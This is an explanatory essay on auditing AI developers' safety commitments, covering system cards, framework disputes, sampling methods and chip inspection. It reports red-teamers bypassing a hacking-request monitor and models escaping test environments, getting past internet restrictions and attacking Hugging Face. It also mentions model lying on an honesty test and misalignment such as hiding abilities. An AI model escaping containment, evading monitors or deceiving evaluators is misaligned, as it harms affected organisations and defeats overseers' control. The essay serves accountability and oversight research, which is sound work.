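AI developers publish much more about their safety work than a clinic puts in its monthly report, but an auditor could check very little of it by recounting. Most of it appears in the system cards or model cards released with new models, which describe what the models can do, how the developer tested them and what risks it found.

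OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a detailed example of self-reporting. It covers a model for writing software, released in February 2026. The card gives test results, lists safeguards and rates the model against OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Some of the results are unfavourable. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found six methods that got past it on every test prompt, and 132 other cases that it should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only about ten hours to develop its own general method of getting past the monitor.

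Other cards contain much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in the same month. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a blog review of the model, Google only summarised the tests that its safety framework calls for. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached several "alert" levels, all of which its predecessor had also reached. Without the detailed results, readers can't judge whether Google drew the right conclusion.

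The G7 group of large economies has tried to make self-reports easier to compare. Under its voluntary scheme, organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. They found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

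The answers were general partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so a "yes" was enough. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models. If an organisation says only that it red-teams its models, an auditor has no particular models or number of tests to check.

### Scores from public documents

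Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the promises those companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and counted only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored 13%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more:

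| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got the points automatically |
| Reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Secure model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9% as the average score for securing model weights, but the company scores average about 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points each. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

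The low average is weak evidence that the weights were insecure. Publishing security arrangements can help a thief, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a company might score zero because it was careful. Some of the companies develop few models or none, so they have few weights to protect. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much risk.

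A good score is also weak evidence of good security, because it measures only what a company has written about its systems. OpenAI had one of the highest scores for securing model weights, but independent researchers who tested its systems directly later found serious flaws. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard, reports that some of the flaws let the researchers read employees' internal messages. Others would have let them see the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said that OpenAI initially disregarded their warnings, while OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately. They found the flaws more than a year after the period that Wang and colleagues scored, and the story does not mention model weights.

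The scores also depended on the researchers' judgement. Two of them independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each had awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute many disagreements to vaguely worded promises, such as one to "advance privacy".

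The researchers marked leniently when they were in doubt. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Lenient marking raises a company's score and missing documents lower it, so the two errors could cancel out, as with administrative coverage.

Different reviewers can also reach different conclusions about the same promise. In 2024, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting vulnerabilities excluded problems with its models, though the company had promised to include them. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme in the meantime,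 or the later reviewers may have applied an easier standard.

Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. By this account, Meta had not run the test it had promised but had apparently not ignored the risk either, and a yes-or-no score can't show both.

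### Three disputes over safety frameworks

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, keeps a public dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. These accounts come from the group making the accusations, although Gallagher includes the companies' replies.

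#### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required extra safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

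OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need those safeguards. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability and that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

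Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release.

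OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card also includes evidence that the model may have had such autonomy. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, observed it making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. Experts were working with it, so this doesn't prove that it could have done the same alone. Without a defined threshold, nobody can say how much autonomy would have triggered the safeguards.

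The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what OpenAI had promised, and examining more cases would not settle that. In February 2026, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make its case partly because OpenAI had published so much. OpenAI had volunteered that it monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and that this did not adequately protect against the risks of internal use. A company that disclosed less might have avoided the accusation. Calvin raised this problem when Google released an update without any safety results, saying that companies that disclose nothing should not get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny.

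#### Google's Deep Think

That update was to Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models for difficult reasoning. Google called it a "major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model available at the time. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

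Google's explanation changed. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Deep Think turned out to be a configuration of this new model. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google still maintained that its framework did not technically require new tests, but said it had run some and would share them soon. The safety reports that followed found Deep Think no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once its higher running costs were taken into account.

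Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get similar or better results from existing models, so developers should test what each model can do with a large budget. But he wrote this when people still believed that Deep Think ran on the older model.

Google says it tested before launch. It could have done so and still published the results late, so outsiders can't confirm or refute the claim from the date of a report. Dated test logs would settle the question, and would also have shown at once that the first explanation was about the wrong model. It is unclear whether the spokesperson was misinformed or misleading.

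#### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a more precise commitment than the other two companies. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it released a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%.

According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher counters that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model can act on a computer. Gallagher describes the framework second-hand, and its exact wording could make xAI's reply more or less convincing. The figures are not in dispute. The numerical limit made the apparent violation easy to spot, but it did not prevent an argument about which models it covered.

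A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could have moved that score by about 3 points either way, so the model's underlying rate of lying might have been above 50%. However, xAI's commitment applied only to the measured score.

#### Disputes over the denominator

In all three cases, the company argued that the promise did not apply, or applied more narrowly than its critics believed. These disputes resemble disagreements over who belongs in a vaccination programme's target population. If a developer can decide after the event that a model was never covered, it can report full compliance without taking the promised step.

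Developers have a strong motive to make such judgements in their own favour. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is evidence that developers have this motive, but not that any of them acted on it.

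### OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with other organisations. The incident led to an unusual amount of disclosure about how OpenAI had run its tests.

OpenAI's earlier public statements were fairly reassuring. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, published five months before, described a large monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex through "standard scaffolds", the usual software for running the model. OpenAI admitted that the system could not stop harm as it happened, but said the results suggested the model was unlikely to be misaligned. It also said it was speeding up work on safeguards for internal use.

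Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to emails seen by The New York Times and described in Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

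The emails don't necessarily contradict the card. The card covered one family of models used through standard software, while the employees were worried about tests of the newest models, which may have run differently. Even if every sentence in the card was true, it could have left readers too confident in OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI's own investigation, published in August as the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), supported the employees' general concern. The company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, which implies that it had not applied them to these tests.

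In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar wrote that the company's models first got past its internet restrictions on May 26. He wrote that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company let the tests continue each time. Casar complained that OpenAI had still not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access, and had neither confirmed nor denied reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

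Without such a count, outsiders can't tell whether the July attack was a rare failure or the most serious of many. They also don't know how many tests were run, so they can't calculate how often the restrictions failed.

OpenAI has not accepted all of the criticism. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to the Chinese news report *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster. The claim that executives added no safeguards after the warnings comes from anonymous employees, while OpenAI itself reported the missed warning signs.

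The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that they had on a plain reading of the framework, because they operated independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating, but called the incident "unprecedented" and an important moment for AI safety.

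Outsiders have even struggled to establish who makes these assessments. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for each main risk area reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both accounts may describe the same arrangement.

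OpenAI's models have escaped from tests, and 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, though OpenAI has had the most incidents that it classed internally as concerning. Comparing these totals could be misleading, because a developer that monitors its tests closely will probably record more incidents than one that doesn't.

### When New York rechecked the city's reviews

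Watchdogs and journalists investigated these cases because something already seemed wrong, so the cases can't show how often developers keep their promises. None of the studies and investigations described here used randomly drawn cases to calculate a compliance rate for a leading AI developer. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review guided by more than 100 experts, which found that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks were still limited.

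New York City's law on hiring software allows a closer comparison between an official check and an independent one. Employers that use automated tools to select job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits measure only whether a tool's results differ by race and gender, a much narrower question than whether an advanced AI model is safe.

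New York City's consumer protection department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check, an independent second examination of the same cases.

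If all 17 problems are real, the city found only about 6% of them. At that detection rate, even a well-designed sample would be uninformative. If 5% of cases were violations, an auditor who noticed only one in 17 of them would need to review more than 1,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding any, compared with 59 for an auditor who noticed them all.

The Comptroller's figures don't give a compliance rate either. One company could account for several of the 17 problems, so dividing 17 by 32 would probably overstate the share of companies at fault. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. They were therefore not a random sample of employers, and an employer that had ignored the law completely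 could not have appeared on those lists.

Complaints were unlikely to expose such employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The city blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the department missed most complaints and apparently overlooked most of the problems in the documents it read. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. For example, it agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate, instead of relying so heavily on documents. But it declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real.

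## What could an auditor sample at an AI developer?

To calculate a compliance rate, an auditor has to decide what counts as a case. This is easy in a vaccination programme, where each child is one case. An AI developer has at least seven kinds of case, and the number of cases of each kind ranges from a few dozen to a billion or more.

A hypothetical AI developer releases 40 models and updates in one year. Its safety framework requires 12 tests before each release, but for four of the releases it skips one of the tests. It also runs 25 models that only its staff use, logs 300 safety incidents and records 2 million accesses to its model weights. Its users have a billion conversations with its models, and it owns 100,000 AI chips.

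| Unit | Promise it bears on | Compliance rate | Who holds the list | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and updates (40) | To test every model before release | Fully tested releases ÷ all releases | The developer, though many releases are public | Examine all |
| Internal deployments (25) | To control the risks of models used inside the company | Deployments with the promised safeguards ÷ all internal deployments | The developer | Examine all, and look for missing ones |
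| Test runs (480 required) | To test properly and report the results accurately | Tests whose results hold up ÷ tests required | The developer, and any outside testers | Check all the records, re-run a sample |
| User conversations (1 billion) | To prevent harmful uses | Conversations without prohibited help ÷ all conversations | The developer | Sample |
| Incident tickets (300) | To investigate and report incidents | Incidents handled as promised ÷ all incidents | The developer | Examine the serious ones, sample the rest |
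| Weight-access records (2 million) | To protect model weights from theft | Authorised accesses ÷ all accesses | The developer | Sample, and search for unusual activity |
| Chips (100,000) | To disclose and test large training runs | Chips whose use matches the developer's account ÷ all its chips | The developer, and partly the chipmakers | Sample |

### Releases and internal models

Forty releases are few enough to examine one by one. If the auditor drew only ten at random, all four faulty releases could be among the 30 left out. Under the formula for short lists, the chance of that is C(36, 10)/C(40, 10), or 30%, so the sample would catch at least one about 70% of the time. On average it would catch one of the four and leave the other three in use.

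| Releases examined | Chance of finding a fault if 4 are faulty | Chance if only 1 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The auditor should therefore examine all 40, but needn't repeat 480 tests to do so. A genuine, dated record shows whether the developer ran a test before the release, and the auditor can re-run a sample to check the results.

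For a list as short as 40 releases, naming the failures would be more useful than reporting a percentage. A developer that kept its promise for 36 of them would score 90% whether the four failures were all minor updates or included its most capable model.

The auditor also needs a definition of a release. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer changes how risky a model is by changing its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use, without changing its weights. If every such change counted as an update, the list could grow from 40 to thousands, and sampling would make sense again. The dispute over Google's Deep Think was partly about whether an update was large enough to need new tests.

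Outsiders can compare the list of releases with public announcements, but they have no such check on versions made for a single customer or on the 25 models in internal use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing only the most visible systems, even though an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product.

The auditor should examine all 25 internal models, but a 26th that isn't on the list may be the greater risk. One way to look for it is compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips are used for. If the listed models account for only 90% of the chips' working time, the auditor has to find out what used the rest. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult, and expect that in less thorough audits the auditor will rely on what the company reports.

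### Test runs and transcripts

An auditor has to list the required tests from the developer's framework, because a skipped test leaves no log and starting from the logs would miss all four violations. The framework requires 12 tests for each of 40 releases, so the list has 480 tests. A random sample of 59, enough to detect a 5% violation rate, would include a skipped test only 41% of the time, because the four skipped tests are less than 1% of the list. But software could compare all 480 with the logs almost instantly.

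Re-running a test takes much more work, so sampling is worthwhile here. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of tests, but more often repeat those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit. Choosing tests this way probably finds more errors per test than a random draw, but it can't show how common errors are among the other results. An auditor could re-run every test with a result close to a limit and a random sample of the rest.

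A second run will rarely give the same score, because a model's answers vary. Suppose a model completes half of 200 tasks. Chance alone could make two runs differ by up to about 10 percentage points (the 95% range, 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/200)). An auditor who gets 54% where the developer reported 50% has therefore not found an error. But if the framework's limit were 52%, the developer should not have relied on a single run to show that the model was below it.

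Auditors can also sample transcripts, the records of what the model did in each attempt, to check whether a tool was broken or the scoring was wrong. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating tests often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran them, or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. Transcripts from one test tend to share the same faults, so an auditor learns more from reading ten transcripts from each of 50 tests than from reading 500 from one.

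### User conversations

Nobody can read a billion conversations, so sampling is the only way to estimate how often the models give prohibited help. If an auditor reads about 3/*p* conversations drawn at random and finds no violations, that is good evidence that the violation rate is below *p*. For example, finding none in 30,000 conversations suggests that fewer than 1 in 10,000 broke the rules, which would still allow up to 100,000 violations in a billion conversations.

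A clean sample can't rule out a rare catastrophe. If exactly one of the billion conversations helped someone build a biological weapon, the chance of finding it among the 30,000 would be 0.003%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 950 million. Even a full reading would cover only what users had tried so far, so testers have to try to cause the worst failures in order to find them. For example, a random sample of ordinary conversations could easily have been clean while GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor still had the weakness that the UK AI Security Institute found.

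The auditor can use reading time better by oversampling suspicious conversations. Suppose an automated filter flags a million conversations. The auditor reads 10,000 of them and finds 200 violations, which implies about 20,000 in the million. The auditor also reads 20,000 unflagged conversations and finds no violations. There could still be up to 150,000 violations among all the unflagged conversations, so most of the uncertainty comes from them.

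A single conversation may also be the wrong unit to sample. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it in another, or when software chains many of its actions together. An auditor reading one conversation at a time could miss harm spread across several.

### How Meta samples Facebook and Instagram

Meta already publishes estimates of this kind for its social networks. According to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), Meta samples individual views of content, and human reviewers decide whether the content broke the rules. At least two people review each item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta uses the results to estimate "prevalence", the share of all views that showed prohibited content.

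For the last quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. It gave only an upper limit of 0.05% for terrorist propaganda, because violations were very rare. A random sample of about 6,000 views with no violations would support that limit, although Meta's sampling is more complicated. The sample covered the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, so prohibited content could have been more common elsewhere on the platforms.

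Meta had the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) assess these figures. Meta promised the assessment in August 2020 (Sarang, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*), and EY signed its opinion in May 2022. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly and had suitable controls, but it expressly gave no opinion on whether the reviewers had labelled content correctly. A back-check, in which outsiders label part of the same sample again, would have tested the reviewers' labelling.

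Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. If 0.02% of views are violations and reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless views as violations, the estimate will be 0.12%, six times too high. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company will use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the tools make different mistakes from the human reviewers, measured prevalence could rise or fall even if actual prevalence stays the same. Running both methods on the same sample would show how much of a change comes from the new method.

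Meta also now measures how often it acts against content by mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, which implies that roughly one action in eleven was wrong. An AI developer could publish the same figure for its filters. Without it, readers might not know whether the developer had reduced prohibited answers by refusing many harmless requests.

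### The EU's sampling rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows auditors to work from samples, but the company may not interfere with the sample size or method. The sample must represent the whole audit period, and the auditor must justify the sample in the report. Before starting, the auditor must decide how large a deviation would affect the conclusion. The company must give the auditor access to the necessary data, staff, premises and test systems.

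The regulation sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. It requires "reasonable" assurance, defined as high but not absolute, so two auditors could follow the rules and draw very different samples.

The first audits under the Digital Services Act found that Facebook and Instagram had not accurately reported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. But good sampling rules achieve little if the auditor mostly reads documents. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, based on most of the first reports, criticises the auditors for doing little testing and for being surprisingly reluctant to examine recommendation systems.

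The Digital Services Act's audit rules now apply directly to an AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The audited period starts four months after OpenAI receives notice, and the first report is due within a year of the period's start, probably by the end of 2027. The audits will cover ChatGPT's search function and its duties under the Act, so they won't necessarily show whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework.

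### Incidents and access to model weights

An auditor could use the example developer's 300 incident tickets to check whether staff investigated each problem as promised. If at least 5% of the tickets were mishandled, a random sample of 54 would give a 95% chance of finding one. But incidents vary in severity, so the auditor should examine every serious one and sample the others, partly to check that staff didn't label serious incidents as minor.

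Tickets omit incidents that nobody reported. To estimate how many are missing, the auditor could sample the raw monitoring logs and check whether each incident found there has a ticket. If 15 of 20 incidents had one, the developer probably recorded about three quarters of its incidents, although with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nine tenths. The method still misses incidents that left no trace in the logs. An estimate like this would have helped outsiders judge the Hugging Face incident.

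Sampling access records is a good way to test routine controls. The auditor could draw 3,000 of the 2 million entries and check that each person had permission and a reason. If all were in order, fewer than 1 in 1,000 accesses probably broke the rules. There could still be almost 2,000 violations, and a single one may be enough for a theft. A skilled thief might also leave no entry. To look for theft, the auditor has to search the whole log for unusual activity and have specialists try to break in.

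The auditor also shouldn't judge the security of the weights by the security of the public product. Brundage and colleagues note that a company can protect its product well while leaving stored weights or training systems exposed, and that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers. Inspecting the data centre isn't enough either. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be easy to confirm that a data centre could prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher level of security that weights need.

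### Inspecting chips at random

A model left off a developer's list still has to run on chips, and outsiders could compile much of the list of chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed inspecting randomly chosen chips to catch large training runs that break a rule. He pointed out that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for such runs, so governments could record each chip at the factory and keep a directory of its owners, which would be the closest equivalent to an independent census.

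The scheme would work as follows:

1. At random times, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a digital fingerprint of that copy.
2. Inspectors draw chips at random from the directory. They check the serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
3. The developer supplies a record of the training run that produced each saved copy, including the data and settings.
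4. Inspectors repeat short sections of the training on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the record is genuine. They can then check whether the run broke any rules.

Shavit's sample size comes from the same reasoning as discovery sampling. Suppose the limit for a training run is about 10²⁵ calculations, and the example developer secretly carries on until it has done twice that. Copies saved before the limit prove nothing, so only the second half counts. On Nvidia's H100 chips, that half takes about 115,000 chip-days. Finishing it in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 of the developer's 100,000 chips, or 3.8%. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A randomly drawn chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and for 90% confidence the inspectors need:

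ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 chips a month

This is about 770 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit found that using fewer chips over a longer period barely improved a developer's odds of escaping detection, since inspectors would have more chances to sample each chip.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of this size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so the estimate would be too low for a much larger stock.

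The plan depends on technology that did not exist when Shavit wrote. Chips would need software that saves the copies and that owners can't disable. There was no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Researchers had also shown that they could fake training records well enough to pass early versions of the check.

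Later proposals also use random sampling but apply it more widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, and recording a random sample of the data that passes between chips. It notes that chips already in use would be harder to trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a way to detect hidden chips without sampling, by comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need.

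US lawmakers have taken up chip tracking for a different purpose, to stop smuggling to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours locating chips roughly by having them respond to remote signals, or "pings", and following up leads with physical inspections. It judges this feasible at a significant cost, but warns that the method's weaknesses have received too little attention. Inspecting chips based on leads is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of how many chips are missing.

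The proposed Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, pings or a company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation would be another self-report. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, so the Act could help build Shavit's directory but not replace his inspections.

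### Why a few developers are not a population of clinics

Auditing four AI developers to estimate compliance across the industry would be much less useful than Gavi's audits, which used four districts to estimate accuracy for a whole country. If two of twelve companies were breaking their safety frameworks, a random sample of four would miss both 42% of the time.

An average compliance rate across companies could hide one careless developer with the most dangerous model. Companies also promise different things, so 90% compliance with a vague framework isn't equivalent to 90% compliance with a strict one. An auditor should therefore examine each leading developer separately and sample randomly within the company, where there are thousands or millions of similar cases.

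### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the company as a whole: its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

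| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and some confidential documents about it | Other systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and undisclosed training runs |
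| 3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, and internal messages about safety | Compromised monitoring equipment, or several parties colluding |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

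At level 1, an auditor who picked one of the example developer's 40 releases at random would have a one in ten chance of choosing a faulty one, and would learn almost nothing about the other 39. At level 2, the auditor could use test logs and release checklists to find missing tests, but only for the releases they examined. The levels measure both depth and breadth of access, but breadth matters more for this promise, because checking simple records for all 40 releases would find more of the violations than studying one release for months.

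For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues also suggest drawing logs at random to detect whether a company has withheld or altered information. At level 4, auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

### Access and confidentiality

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. The Frontier Model Forum notes that exactly replicating a test may be impossible if doing so would reveal trade secrets, or if the test relies on computer systems that the company can't safely share. It is also often hard for the assessor to get the nearly identical model and full test instructions that replication requires. Repeating many tests takes a lot of time and computing power. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that a review could damage a company's reputation, although a company has little reason to object to this if it has broken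 its promises.

These limits affect some units more than others. An auditor can confirm that 480 dated records exist without seeing the dangerous details of any test. Re-running a test of biological weapons knowledge is much more sensitive, and reading users' conversations raises privacy problems even if the company has nothing to hide.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where advisers read confidential files in a closed room or on monitored devices. Auditors could run their tests in a secure environment that also prevents the developer from watching. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this with OpenMined, a developer of privacy tools, but only on small systems not in public use.

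Auditors also need to disclose how much access they had, because a reader who doesn't know which records they could reach can't tell what a clean sample rules out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access or resources, and none described them fully. The scores measure only disclosure, so some of the evaluators may have had excellent access.

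If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. In the example, if the developer provided records for only 35 of its 40 releases, the auditor could confirm at most 35 as compliant and would report the other five as unverified.

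## How can an organisation pass the check without keeping the commitment?

Polio surveyors in Pakistan rely on the ink mark on a child's finger to tell whether the child was vaccinated. If a vaccinator marks a child without giving the oral drops, which health officials call fake finger-marking, the child looks vaccinated to anyone who checks later.

For years, official reviews of polio vaccination have described children being falsely marked as vaccinated. In *Meeting of the Technical Advisory Group (TAG) on Polio Eradication in Pakistan* (2019), outside experts listed this among long-standing problems that came to light in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province only after a major outbreak, and added that the programme had been poor at detecting such problems. Mbaeyi, Baig and colleagues warned in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2023) that false marks could lead surveys in some areas to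 overstate how many children had been vaccinated.

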